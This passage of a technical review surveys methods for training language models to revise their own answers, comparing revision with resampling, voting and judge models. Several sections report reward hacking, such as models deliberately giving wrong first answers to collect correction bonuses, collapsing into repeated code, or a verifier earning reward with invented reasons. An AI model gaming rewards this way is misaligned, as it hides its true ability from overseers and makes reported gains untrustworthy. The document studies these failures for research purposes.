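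Self-Disagreement, Abbasloo and Cheng's own method, trains the model on the same kind of exchange as the test. The model earns a reward for a correct first answer, a correct final answer and a correct verdict on the argument. It loses reward if it gives up a correct answer or stays wrong after a correct argument. Training never updates the model on the argument itself, so the model can't learn to make its objections weaker.

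To separate good revision from good first answers, Abbasloo and Cheng then gave every model the same first answers, written by the untrained model, and the same outside arguments against them. With arguments from Gemini-3.8-flash, Qwen trained with SCoRe ended at 51.6%, below the untrained model's 52.3%, while Self-Disagreement reached 66.4%. SCoRe stayed within 1.4 points of the untrained model in all four combinations of model and challenger. Its advantage in the table therefore seems to come from easier drafts and arguments rather than better judgement.

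This isn't a failed replication of Kumar and colleagues' result, because SCoRe's training included no arguments and the test didn't use SCoRe's own retry instruction. The test drafts matched those in SCoRe's training, but the rest of the input didn't. Self-Disagreement had an advantage because it was trained on the kind of input used in the test.

Practice alone wasn't enough. When Qwen went through the same exchanges in training but was rewarded only for its first answer, it gave up a right answer on 14.0% of questions, compared with 10.3% for the untrained model and 1.0% after full Self-Disagreement. Replacing the model's own arguments with ones from the larger Qwen3-14B didn't help either, as the gain over the untrained model was 5.1 points with the larger model's arguments and 5.9 with its own.

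Self-Disagreement also made the model harder to persuade when it was wrong. On a set of 327 questions with seventeen challengers, the trained Qwen kept a right answer against a wrong challenge 89% of the time, up from 53%, but accepted a right challenge only 53% of the time, down from 84%. The overall result improved because the gain was larger than the loss. Most of SCoRe's original improvement similarly came from changing fewer right answers to wrong ones.

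*A Rolling Stone Gathers No Moss* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tested SCoRe more directly, because its prompt for a second attempt was worded almost the same as SCoRe's. The model trained was Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which reads both images and text. The table shows the results averaged over eight benchmarks.

| Training | First attempt | Second attempt | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.4% | 50.2% | −5.2 |
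| Ordinary RL (GRPO) | 57.0% | 55.8% | −1.2 |
| SCoRe | 51.8% | 54.3% | +2.5 |
| AdaPO | 57.6% | 60.2% | +2.6 |

SCoRe did produce revision here, and the model's second attempts were better than its first on seven of the eight benchmarks. But its first attempts were worse than the untrained model's on seven benchmarks. On MMMU, a set of college-level questions with images, first-attempt accuracy fell from 54.3% to 39.4%. Even the SCoRe model's second attempts were on average about a percentage point less accurate than the untrained model's first attempts. Kumar and colleagues had seen no such loss with Gemini.

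Both teams ran SCoRe as a baseline for their own methods, and baselines often get less tuning. Their results still show that SCoRe doesn't necessarily work on another model.

### Rewards that encourage a wrong first answer

Kumar and colleagues kept the correction bonus out of the first answer's reward so that training wouldn't reward deliberately wrong first answers. Three later teams used rewards that covered the whole exchange, and in all three cases the model exploited the reward.

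In Wang and colleagues' experiment, first-attempt accuracy collapsed when the reward for correcting an answer was higher than the reward for keeping a right one. When keeping a right answer had the higher reward, the second attempt was barely better than the first. In *Learning Self-Correction in Vision-Language Models via Rollout Augmentation*, Ding, Qiu and colleagues (2026) set a reward of 1.0 for correcting a wrong answer and 0.75 for keeping a right one. After about 200 training steps, their model would reach the right answer in its reasoning, state a wrong one, and then correct it.

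*MM-ReCoder* reports the same effect in a model that writes code to reproduce a chart. Without a bonus for improvement, its first attempts scored 81.8 out of 100 and its second attempts 83.9. With a small bonus, the first attempts fell to 66.7 while the second attempts scored 84.3. The measured improvement rose from about 2 points to nearly 18, although the final charts were hardly better. A large gain between attempts is therefore weak evidence of revision unless the first attempts are as good as they were before training.

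AdaPO, Wang and colleagues' method, changes the reward from question to question. The model samples several first answers, and P is the share of them that are wrong. A right second answer then earns

reward = base + K · (P − θ)

where θ is a threshold. K is positive if the first answer was wrong and negative if it was right. On a question the model usually gets wrong, correcting an answer earns more than keeping one, and on a question it usually gets right, the order reverses. Whenever correction earns more, AdaPO also strengthens the KL penalty on the first answer, which makes deliberate mistakes harder to learn. With a fixed reward in place of the adaptive one, accuracy went from 55.1% on the first attempt to 53.8% on the second.

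### Successful corrections are rare

RL can only reinforce a correction that the model happens to make. Ding and colleagues measured how rarely this happens with Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, a reasoning model that got 79.8% of the test problems right. When they added the word "Wait" to its finished answers and let it continue, it corrected its answers to 0.3% of all problems, or about 1.5% of those it had got wrong, and changed right answers to wrong ones on 0.2%. Adding "Alternatively" produced no corrections. A prompt that encouraged correction during RL brought the share of successful corrections to just under 1%.

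GRPO compares responses in groups of eight, so if 0.3% of responses contain a successful correction, at most about 2% of groups will include one. The other groups may still improve the model's first answers, but they contain no examples of a wrong answer being corrected.

The problem is less severe for some models. Gemini 1.5 Flash fixed 4.6% of MATH problems before SCoRe, and at that rate up to 31% of groups of eight would include a correction.

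### Making new pairs from old attempts

Ding and colleagues' method, Octopus, builds corrections out of attempts the model has already written. The model writes a full solution, a special marker and a second full solution in one response. Octopus takes eight such responses to a question and pairs every first solution with every second solution, giving 64 pairs.

Suppose the model never changes its verdict, so that three of the eight responses are right in both halves and five are wrong in both. None of them contains a correction. Recombining them gives 15 pairs in which a wrong solution comes before a right one:

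| | Right second solution | Wrong second solution |
|---|---|---|
| **Right first solution** | 9 pairs | 15 pairs |
| **Wrong first solution** | 15 pairs | 25 pairs |

Octopus keeps the eight original responses and adds eight of the new pairs, chosen to balance successes and failures. It prefers wrong-to-right pairs among the successes. Welleck and colleagues similarly paired worse answers with better ones, but Octopus uses the pairs for RL and draws them from the model as it changes.

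The weakness of the new pairs is that each second solution was generated to follow a different first solution. It can't refer to the particular mistake in the one it is now paired with, so the model may learn to solve the problem again rather than to find and repair the error. Octopus also needs complete second solutions, because a partial repair would make no sense after a different first solution.

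Before RL, Ding and colleagues taught the model this format with 10,000 examples. The model wrote the first solution in each example, and a larger model that was given the right answer wrote the second. When they used the model's own second solutions instead, its outputs became less varied and RL improved it less. Both versions used on-policy drafts, but the larger model's better revisions gave RL a better starting point.

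The RL has two stages, and the first works much like SCoRe's Stage I. The second stage also trains the first solution, but only when both solutions are right or both are wrong. This keeps training from reinforcing the wrong first answer in a successful correction.

| Training of Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct | Average on seven benchmarks |
|---|---|
| None | 62.2 |
| SFT on the format only | 63.4 |
| Octopus without new pairs | 67.4 |
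| Octopus with random pairs | 68.6 |
| Octopus without the first RL stage | 69.8 |
| Ordinary RL, sixteen responses per question | 70.7 |
| Full Octopus | 71.7 |

Octopus lost 4.3 points without recombination, and random pairs recovered only 1.2 of them, so the choice of pairs matters. But full Octopus beat ordinary RL by just one point. Its advantage in efficiency is clearer, since it needs only eight fresh responses per question and each training step takes 28% less time.

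### Several revisions of the same draft

GRPO's comparisons are noisy when every response in a group starts with a different draft. One response may get a higher reward than another because its draft was better, which makes the reward a poor measure of the revision. *MM-ReCoder* samples one draft and has the model revise it eight times, so any difference in reward comes from the revision.

Training begins with this shared draft and updates the model only on the revisions. A second stage samples separate drafts and trains the model on both attempts. The scores below compare each chart's text, colours, layout and type with the original, and the last three columns give shares of charts.

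| RL strategy | First attempt | Second attempt | Improved | Made worse | Code repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both attempts together | 81.8 | 83.9 | 3.4% | 2.6% | 46.9% |
| Shared draft only | 79.8 | 82.6 | 14.4% | 8.4% | 16.8% |
| Shared draft, then both together | 83.7 | 86.0 | 12.1% | 8.2% | 21.6% |
| The same, with first-attempt reward and bonus in the second stage | 83.7 | 83.5 | 1.8% | 2.7% | 81.1% |

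When the model trained on both attempts from the start, it repeated its code almost half the time. *MM-ReCoder* attributes this to the starting model's poor revisions. If changing a working program usually makes it worse, the model does best by repeating it, and it learns to do so through RL before it learns to revise. Sharing the draft prevented most of the repetition, but the result is fragile, because a different reward in the second stage brought behaviour collapse back (last row).

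Before revising, the model sees the chart its code produced or an error message, so it isn't working unaided. Part of the rise in score comes from repairing code that didn't run. The final version of *MM-ReCoder*, which was trained with an extra reward for visual quality, scored 84.8 after two attempts, while a version trained with RL on single attempts scored 84.3 with one. Further attempts raised the score to 86.5 by the fourth, after which it levelled off.

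### Practice on a pool of known mistakes

Another way to get more corrections is to start only from wrong drafts. *ScRPO* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) trains a reasoning model with ordinary RL and saves its wrong answers to questions it gets right about a third to two thirds of the time. Every five training steps, the method gives the model questions from this pool along with its wrong solutions. The model then writes an explanation of what went wrong and tries again.

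The model earns a reward when its new attempt is right, but the update applies only to the explanation. The aim is to teach the model which kinds of explanation lead to a successful correction, without directly training it to answer that question.

During training, the average reward on the pool rose from 0.084 to a peak of 0.190 for a model with 1.5 billion weights, and from 0.152 to a peak of 0.319 for one with 7 billion. These peaks correspond to fix rates of roughly 19% and 32%, which are low for questions that the same models often solve from scratch. This suggests that a wrong solution in the prompt makes the model more likely to repeat the same mistake.

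Compared with GRPO alone, the extra practice raised average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks from 62.5% to 64.8% for the smaller model and from 76.4% to 77.8% for the larger one. But the pool contains no correct drafts, and the model is always told in the prompt that the solution is wrong, so it doesn't practice deciding whether to revise. The same was true of RISE.

### Drift when one set of weights has several jobs

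A model that learns to revise with the same weights it uses to answer may become worse at answering. *Co-Evolving Policy and Reward for Code Generation* looked for this in Qwen2.5-Coder-3B. Training changed only an adapter, a set of added weights that makes up about 1% of the total.

In the comparison run, the adapter learned to write programs through RL, with test results as the reward. In the main run, the same adapter also learned by SFT to pick the better of two programs and to repair a failing program from its error message. It therefore served as both the generator and a judge of its own work. After five rounds, the two runs had diverged:

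| | RL only | RL plus judging and repair |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence from the original model | 0.0024 | 0.0822 |
| Average length of programs in training | about 180 tokens | 95 tokens |
| HumanEval accuracy (79.6% before training) | 79.6% | 77.1% |

The second model had moved 34 times as far from the original by this measure, even though it had the stronger KL penalty. Its pass rate on training problems rose from 59% after the first round to 66% after the fifth, while its accuracy on HumanEval fell. Repair didn't improve either. The untrained model fixed 4 of 34 failing programs, and the trained one fixed 3 of 36 after its sixth round.

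The drift in KL and length is large, but the evidence of harm is weak. The HumanEval gap is about four problems and comes from a single training run. The second model also received more updates, and the study didn't test whether the extra updates alone would have caused some of the drift.

If judging and repair had used their own adapter, training them couldn't have changed how the generator writes. But the study didn't test this setup, so it doesn't show that a separate adapter would have learned to repair programs any better. The weakness may instead have been the repair examples, because each target was another correct program for the same problem, not a repair of the failing one, and the model learned from them by imitation rather than RL.

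Sharing weights doesn't always harm first answers. In Abbasloo and Cheng's experiments with Qwen, Self-Disagreement's first answers scored 1.5 points higher than those from RL on single answers, and with Gemma the two were about equal. Any loss seems to depend on what else the model is trained to do and how its first answer affects the reward.

### Revision inside one long response

Most current reasoning models learn to revise within a single response rather than in a second turn. In training, the model writes a long response in which it may propose an answer, check it and revise it. A checker grades only the final answer, and the reward applies to the whole response. If responses that include a successful correction end in right answers more often, RL makes such corrections more common.

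This reward has the same ambiguity that led to behaviour collapse with two turns. A response that reaches the right answer at once and then confirms it three times gets the same reward as one that corrects a mistake. When a correction succeeds, the reward also reinforces the preceding mistake.

Ding and colleagues trained their model on its two-solution format with a reward of 1 or 0 based only on the final answer. Accuracy before and after the marker rose together and stayed nearly equal throughout training, so the model learned to solve problems but not to correct its solutions. Their test with "Wait" also suggests this, because extra thinking almost never changed whether the answer was right.

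Guo and colleagues' results on picture puzzles seem to conflict with this, since all eleven of their models' final answers were more accurate than the first candidates they considered. But Guo and colleagues measured the change from the first candidate, while Ding and colleagues added "Wait" after the model had already finished checking. Both results could hold if models make most of their corrections early and spend the rest of the response confirming the answer. This explanation is still a guess, because the two tests used different models and problems. Researchers could test it by recording the candidate answer at several points in the same response and counting how often it changes from wrong to right and from right to wrong.

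Expressions of doubt are a poor measure of correction. *Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs* gives an example in which Qwen2-7B has to find what share of the working day a custodian spends cleaning 80 classrooms, at 15 minutes each, over five 8-hour days. The model divided the 1,200 minutes of cleaning by the 480 minutes in one day and got 250%. It noted that this was impossible and that there must be a mistake, then repeated the same calculation over and over.

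The paper's method, SFS-DPO, trains corrections at the level of a single step. It first teaches the model to prefer a right next step to a wrong one. Each example in the second stage then contains a problem x, some correct steps and one wrong step. The model learns to prefer a continuation c, which admits the mistake and gives the right step, over s, the step that would follow if nobody noticed the mistake. With h standing for everything written so far, the loss is

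−log σ( β · [ log π(c | x, h) / π_ref(c | x, h) − log π(s | x, h) / π_ref(s | x, h) ] )

where π is the model in training, π_ref is a frozen reference copy, σ is the logistic function and β sets how strongly the loss responds to the difference. This directly rewards a change of course after a mistake, which a reward for the final answer doesn't do. After training with a version of the method that adds explanations of each error, the model still misdiagnosed the custodian problem at first. It then noticed the five days and reached the right answer, 50%.

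SFS-DPO produced small gains across seven models, raising average accuracy by 1.1 points on MATH and 0.7 on GSM8K. The first stage alone raised it by 0.9 and 0.3, so the correction stage added less than half a point on each. The training examples came from a fixed dataset of 8,416 items rather than from each model's own mistakes, which may have limited what the models learned.

Detecting errors more often didn't raise accuracy either. The paper compares SFS-DPO with S²R, a 2025 method that uses RL to teach a model to judge its own solutions and try again when it judges one wrong. When both methods started from Llama-3.1-8B, the S²R model flagged 55% of wrong steps and the SFS-DPO model flagged 33%. But the S²R model scored 48.7% on MATH, below the starting model's 50.4%, while the SFS-DPO model scored 51.0%.

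## Is revising a draft better than sampling another answer?

Every revision takes at least one extra generation, which an engineer could instead use to sample a second, independent answer from the same generator without training a corrector. A rise in accuracy from draft to revision therefore isn't enough to justify a corrector. The revision has to help more than a fresh sample would, and whether it does depends on how the system chooses among its answers.

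### Voting and judging

Majority voting samples N answers to the same prompt and returns the most common one. It needs no training, and with enough samples it works whenever the right answer is more common than any single wrong one. For example, if a generator solves a problem 30% of the time and its mistakes are scattered over many different answers, a large vote will find the right answer, but if it gives one wrong answer 40% of the time, taking more samples makes that answer more likely to win. Voting also requires answers that a program can compare, which rules out essays and proofs.

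Best of N uses a judge model to score each answer, instead of counting how often each answer appears, and returns the one with the highest score. This method can pick a right answer that came up only once, but it can also pick a wrong answer that looks convincing.

Voting between two samples is no more accurate on average than taking one, because there is no majority when they disagree and the choice between them is random. Revising a draft once therefore beats voting between two samples if the revision corrects more answers than it spoils.

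A judge raises the bar. A fresh sample is like the output of a corrector that ignores the draft. If it simply replaced the draft, it would on average fix as many answers as it broke. A perfect judge would keep the fixes and reject the breaks, so only the fix rate would matter. If p is the generator's chance of solving a given problem, the fix rate of a fresh sample is

average of p(1 − p) ÷ average of (1 − p)

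taken over all the problems. Suppose p is 90% on half of them and 10% on the other half. A fresh sample then fixes 18% of wrong drafts, and a perfect judge with two samples raises accuracy from 50% to 59%. A corrector that fixes 10% of wrong drafts and breaks 2% of right ones would reach 54% alone and 55% with the same judge. Its net gain is positive, but the engineer would do better to sample again.

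### GLoRe: when, where and how to revise

In *GLoRe*, Havrilla, Raparthy and colleagues (2024) compared trained correctors combined with a judge against best-of-three sampling. They split revision into deciding when a draft needs it, finding the first mistake, and fixing it. Their models were versions of Llama 2 with 7 and 13 billion weights, and the only outside help was the answer key to the training problems. They first trained the generator on its own correct answers over several rounds until its accuracy stopped rising.

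An outcome judge's score determines when to revise. The judge is trained on the generator's samples, with every step in a sample labeled "right" or "wrong" according to the final answer. Its score partway through a solution therefore predicts whether this generator will reach the right answer, which makes it a poor guide to where a mistake is. For example, if the generator usually fails at division, the judge may give a division problem a low score before the generator has written any steps.

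Havrilla and colleagues trained a stepwise judge for that job. The generator continued from each step of a solution eight times, and the step counted as valid if any continuation reached the right answer. They threw out continuations that ignored the earlier results, since those could reach the right answer despite an earlier mistake. On GSM8K, the stepwise judge for the 13-billion-parameter model classified 81% of steps correctly, compared with 73% for the outcome judge. The outcome judge was better on whole answers, at 85% against 80%, so they used the stepwise judge for steps and the outcome judge for whole answers.

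Havrilla and colleagues trained one model to act as both a global and a local corrector. The global corrector reads the question and the draft. Its training pairs match wrong solutions with right solutions to the same question, as Welleck and colleagues' did. The local corrector also gets a marker in front of the first wrong step. To make its training pairs, Havrilla and colleagues took a wrong solution, went back to the last valid step, and used a continuation from there that reached the right answer.

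Local and global correctors suit different drafts. If a draft is correct until it reaches a division by a fraction, which the model is bad at, a local corrector has to attempt the division again, while a global corrector can look for another way to solve the problem. If only the last line is wrong, a local corrector can change that line, but a global corrector has to redo the solution.

Revising every draft with the global corrector lowered the smaller model's accuracy on GSM8K and raised accuracy by at most about a point elsewhere. Qu and colleagues report that the smaller model scored 48.2% on GSM8K before revision, 47.4% after global revision and 51.6% after local revision. When the correctors revised only wrong drafts, the scores were 59.2% with the global corrector and 59.7% with the local one. By the net-gain formula, the global corrector made about a quarter of the right drafts wrong,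 and the local one about a sixth.

The correctors were much more useful on drafts that really were wrong:

| Share of wrong GSM8K drafts fixed | 7 billion weights | 13 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Global corrector | 20.3% | 28.1% |
| Local corrector, error located by outcome judge | 18.2% | 26.2% |
| Local corrector, error located by stepwise judge | 21.1% | 28.3% |
| Global or local (stepwise judge) | 28.0% | 41.2% |

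The 41% counts a draft as fixed if either revision is right, so a system using both correctors still needs a way to pick the right one. If each corrector fixes 28% and together they fix 41%, both must fix the same 15%, which is more than half of what each one fixes. Havrilla and colleagues therefore overstate the difference when they describe the problems the two correctors solve as "largely disjoint".

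In the full system, the outcome judge scores the draft and both revisions and returns the one with the highest score. This raised the larger model's accuracy on GSM8K from 53% to 65%. A perfect judge choosing among the same three candidates would have reached about 72%.

The comparison with best of three used the same judge to choose among three samples from the generator. Revision won by around 8 points on GSM8K, but best of three came much closer on SVAMP, a set of shorter word problems. The correctors had extra training on right answers, but that probably isn't the main reason for the gap, because training on such answers had already stopped improving the generator. The revision system also has to run the stepwise judge on each draft. Three candidates is a small number, so the result doesn't show which method would do better with thirty.

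### What a judge does for a mismatched corrector

Let k be the chance that the judge picks the right answer when exactly one of the draft and the revision is right. The net gain becomes

(1 − a)·f·k − a·b·(1 − k)

where a is the accuracy of the drafts, f the fix rate and b the break rate. The judge loses a few fixes and blocks most of the breaks. Take again the generator that is right 95% of the time and the corrector that fixes 30% of wrong drafts and breaks 4% of right ones. The table adds a break rate of 12%, as the corrector might have after someone replaced the generator.

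| Break rate | Every revision accepted | Judge right 80% of the time | Judge right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | −2.3 points | +0.4 | +1.0 |
| 12% | −9.9 points | −1.1 | +0.2 |

The higher break rate lowers the score by 7.6 points without a judge, but by less than one point with the better judge. A judge can't supply the fixes that a mismatched corrector fails to make, though, and it may be less accurate on answers unlike those it was trained on. GLoRe's outcome judge was trained on the generator's samples and still worked on the correctors' revisions, but those came from a model of the same family and size.

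Using a model that hasn't been trained to judge answers may be worse than using no judge. In *Sample More, Reflect Less*, Mirzaei (2026) had small Qwen2.5 models answer each question eight times and pick the best of their own answers, then compared each pick with a majority vote over the same eight answers.

| Model size | GSM8K, model picks | GSM8K, majority vote | MATH-500, model picks | MATH-500, majority vote |
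|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 71.3% | 79.3% | 46.7% | 58.0% |
| 3 billion | 84.0% | 89.3% | 52.0% | 69.3% |
| 7 billion | 90.7% | 92.7% | 71.3% | 72.7% |

The smallest model chose the first answer on the list about three quarters of the time. By 7 billion weights, the difference was too small to distinguish from chance on 150 questions. Mirzaei notes that other researchers have found trained judges of about this size that beat voting, and concludes that training is what makes a judge worth using.

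### Five attempts in a row against five at once

RISE takes a vote over a model's five successive attempts, so the natural rival is a vote over five independent first attempts by the same model. Qu and colleagues ran that comparison on GSM8K:

| Model | Better answers in training came from | First attempt | Five independent attempts | Five successive attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, two rounds | Stronger model | 37.3% | 51.0% | 55.0% |
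| Mistral 7B | Stronger model | 35.3% | 50.6% | 59.2% |
| Mistral 7B | Itself | 36.8% | 44.4% | 39.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | Itself | 65.6% | 80.7% | 73.8% |

Revising a draft worked better than sampling again when a stronger model had supplied the better answers, but worse when the model had only its own. Mistral's result in the second case is worse than it looks, because a vote among five of its answers had already reached 49.4% before any training.

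Qu and colleagues argue that a model trained on the best of its own samples has to match best-of-N sampling before it can do better, and that one round of training wasn't enough. On the harder MATH problems, with a stronger model's help, Llama 2 scored 10.4% with both successive and independent attempts, while Mistral scored 18.4% with successive attempts and 9.5% with independent ones.

For the same number of attempts, revising takes somewhat more compute and time than sampling independent answers. Each revision has to process the earlier attempts, and revisions can't run in parallel.

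Combining sampling with revision may work best. In the SCoRe experiments, with a budget of 32 answers per MATH problem, voting over 32 independent samples gained 7.4 points, while voting over 16 samples with one revision of each gained 10.5. Revision seems to help in a different way from voting, since it can shift votes towards the right answer before they are counted. It would also be useful to know how 32 samples from the model trained by RL on single answers would do, because its first attempts were slightly more accurate than SCoRe's.

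### Comparisons at equal cost

For models with no training in revision, revising a draft has not proved better than sampling more answers. Mirzaei counted every token each method generated, including critiques, and compared the method with a majority vote that used the same number. In 36 comparisons over seven methods, none was reliably better than voting and ten were reliably worse. At 7 billion weights, Self-Refine scored 3.6 points below the vote on GSM8K and 6.3 below it on MATH-500. He also found that Reflexion, which retries only when the model judges its own answer wrong, never retried on the smallest model. It therefore produced a single ordinary answer, and a user could not have known this from the output.

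*Adaptive Replay Refinement* (Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues, 2026) tries to combine the benefits of revising and sampling. Its system revises a draft until a revision reproduces it exactly. The model always chooses its most probable token when it revises, so any further revision would change nothing. The system then starts a fresh sample, and it takes a vote at the end. With a Qwen model built for mathematics, 49% of first revisions changed nothing.

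With equal computation, this system tied with majority voting on three of five mathematics tests and lost on the other two by up to 7.3 points. It used so much of its computation on revisions that it collected about a sixth as many votes. On MATH-500 it scored 84.6%, but only 81.5% when it didn't replace finished drafts with fresh samples, so much of the benefit came from the fresh samples.

The net gain from revision is the number of wrong answers fixed minus the number of right answers broken, as a share of all revisions. Across combinations of model and test, it had a correlation of 0.76 with the revising system's lead over voting. When the net gain was above 0.25%, the revising system led by 1.3 points on average, and when it was negative, voting led by 8.7. An engineer can measure the net gain on a few hundred labelled problems before choosing a method.

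Both studies used models that had not been trained to revise. *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (2024) tested a model that had been, along with a judge to choose among its answers. On easy questions, using all the available computation for successive revisions worked best, while harder questions needed a mixture of revisions and fresh starts. A likely reason is that a draft for an easy question is usually close to right, whereas a draft for a hard one may rest on the wrong approach. Choosing the mixture by difficulty matched or beat best-of-N sampling with up to four times less computation.

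Voting over more samples can't correct a mistake that most of them share. In Abbasloo and Cheng's test, where a model argues against its answer before giving a final one, a vote over 64 final answers raised untrained Qwen3-8B from 50.0% to 52.2%, still below its score before arguing. One extra round of revision left it at 50.1%.

### When a program checks the proof

Lean, a language for writing mathematics that a computer can check, accepts a proof only if every step is valid. Because this check is nearly perfect, broken drafts do no harm, and revising and sampling again need to be compared only on how many proofs they find.

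*Compile to Compress* (2026) compares revising a draft with sampling another answer, using a control that most work on revision lacks. One copy of Kimina-Prover, an 8-billion-parameter model, learned to revise failed proofs, and another copy had further training on proofs written directly. The first two score columns use 64 attempts per problem.

| Kimina-Prover 8B | miniF2F (competition problems) | PutnamBench (university competition), solved | PutnamBench with 256 attempts |
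|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 77.46% | 10 | 10 |
| Trained on direct proofs | 75.41% | 12 | 16 |
| Trained to revise | 81.15% | 17 | 21 |

Revising a draft works better than sampling another answer when both get the same number of attempts, and extra training alone doesn't explain the difference. On PutnamBench, revision solved five more problems, and that gap stayed the same as the budget grew.

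Whether to revise also depends on the particular draft. *Compiler-Guided Adaptive Proof Search with Cross-Model Synergy on Context-Dependent Theorem Proving* (2026) took ten failed proofs of one theorem and tried to repair each of them five times. Some were usually fixed within a few steps, while others almost never were. Success depended more on the starting proof than on luck within a run, which is a good reason to abandon a draft that resists repair. Lean can't rank two failed proofs, so the system uses a model to compare them and replaces its current best proof only if the model judges the revision more promising.

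Seeing earlier mistakes may matter less than one would expect. *VERITAS* (2026) reports on a system that builds Lean proofs by searching for one step at a time. In its search phase, the system solved 37 theorems with Claude Haiku 5.5 and 53 with GPT-6 Luna. When the experimenters hid the rejected attempts and Lean's error messages, it lost only four theorems with Haiku and five with Luna.

The better choice may also depend on the model's strength. *Multi-Dimensional Reference-Free Refinement for Autoformalization* (2026) found that, when translating mathematical statements into formal language, weaker models gained more from independent samples and stronger ones gained more from repeated revision.

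### Separate roles, often the same model

Lean can't check proofs written in ordinary language, and these proofs have no short answer to vote on. Recent systems rely on a model to judge them, and most divide the work into writing, checking and revising.

Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) found in *DeepSeekMath-V2* that a model asked to write and assess a proof in one go tended to call it correct, even when a separate verifier easily found flaws. They therefore used RL to train a verifier to list a proof's problems and score it 0, 0.5 or 1, with a reward based on human experts' scores. A verifier could earn that reward by giving the right score for invented reasons, so they trained a second model to check whether the listed problems were real. With this check in the reward, the average quality of the verifier's reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96.

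The verifier then helped train the generator. The proof's score made up 76% of the reward, and the other 24% depended on how accurately the generator assessed its proof. When a proof contained a mistake, the generator therefore received a higher reward for reporting it than for not reporting it.

A single model writes, checks and revises the proofs. It starts with 64 proofs and checks each one 64 times. It then pairs each of the 64 best proofs with eight of the reports from its checks and writes a revision for every pair, or 512 revisions a round. The search stops after sixteen rounds or when a proof passes all 64 checks. The model solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) this way. In a simpler test, scores rose as the model made up to eight successive attempts, but each attempt also added computation, so the rise doesn't show that revising works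 better than starting again.

*An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) describes a similar method for Nvidia's Nemotron models, in which three versions of the model write proofs and a panel of versions scores them. In each round, all three writers receive up to 16 of the best proofs, along with criticisms. Each writer produces four revisions of each proof, for a total of up to 192. Each writer therefore revises the others' drafts as well as its own.

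Google DeepMind's Aletheia has a generator, a verifier and a reviser, all of which call a Gemini base model. In Google DeepMind's (2026) flowchart, the verifier passes correct solutions straight to the output and sends those that need minor fixes to the reviser. The roles have separate contexts because the verifier finds flaws that the generator missed when the generator's reasoning is hidden from it. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* that a long train of thought may misleadingly support a wrong answer.

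Aletheia was compared with Gemini Deep Think, which explores several lines of reasoning in parallel, and both used the same base model. Aletheia scored 93% on a set of 30 olympiad-level proofs, higher than Deep Think scored with any amount of computation tested. Deep Think also solved only 8 of 13 problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős that Aletheia had solved, even though it used about twice as much computation as Aletheia. This comparison favours Aletheia because the 13 problems were chosen from its successes. Both tests compare whole systems, so neither measures how much the reviser adds.

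The verifier also makes many mistakes on open problems. Given 700 Erdős problems, Aletheia returned 212 candidate solutions. Mathematicians were able to assess 200 of these and found that 137 were fundamentally flawed.

*QED*, an open-source proof system, also separates its prover from its verifier, because a shared context had led to circular reasoning. *QED* (2026) reports that with GPT-5.5 in both roles, the verifier accepted 17 of 214 proofs, and experts upheld all 17. This is encouraging, but 17 cases are too few to rule out that 10% of the proofs the verifier accepts are wrong, and the result doesn't show how many correct proofs it rejected.

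*Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?* (2026) tests the value of checking more directly. It removed the verifier from a loop in which Qwen3-4B-Thinking tries to rediscover algorithms that training had made it forget. The recovery rate was 20.5% without the verifier's feedback, 30.1% when the same model wrote the feedback, and 36.6% when the stronger DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote it. Without feedback, the model's answers grew shorter over successive rounds and sometimes attributed its failures to the tests.

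A better checking procedure can also make up for a weaker model. OSVerify uses one agent to propose errors in a proof and another to confirm them. Liu (2026), in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, describes a number theory manuscript in which Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra found no error in twelve rounds of review. OSVerify, running on the older GPT-5.6 Sol, found an error and suggested fixes. Liu helped develop the systems he describes and selected the cases himself, so the cases show that this can happen, but not how often.
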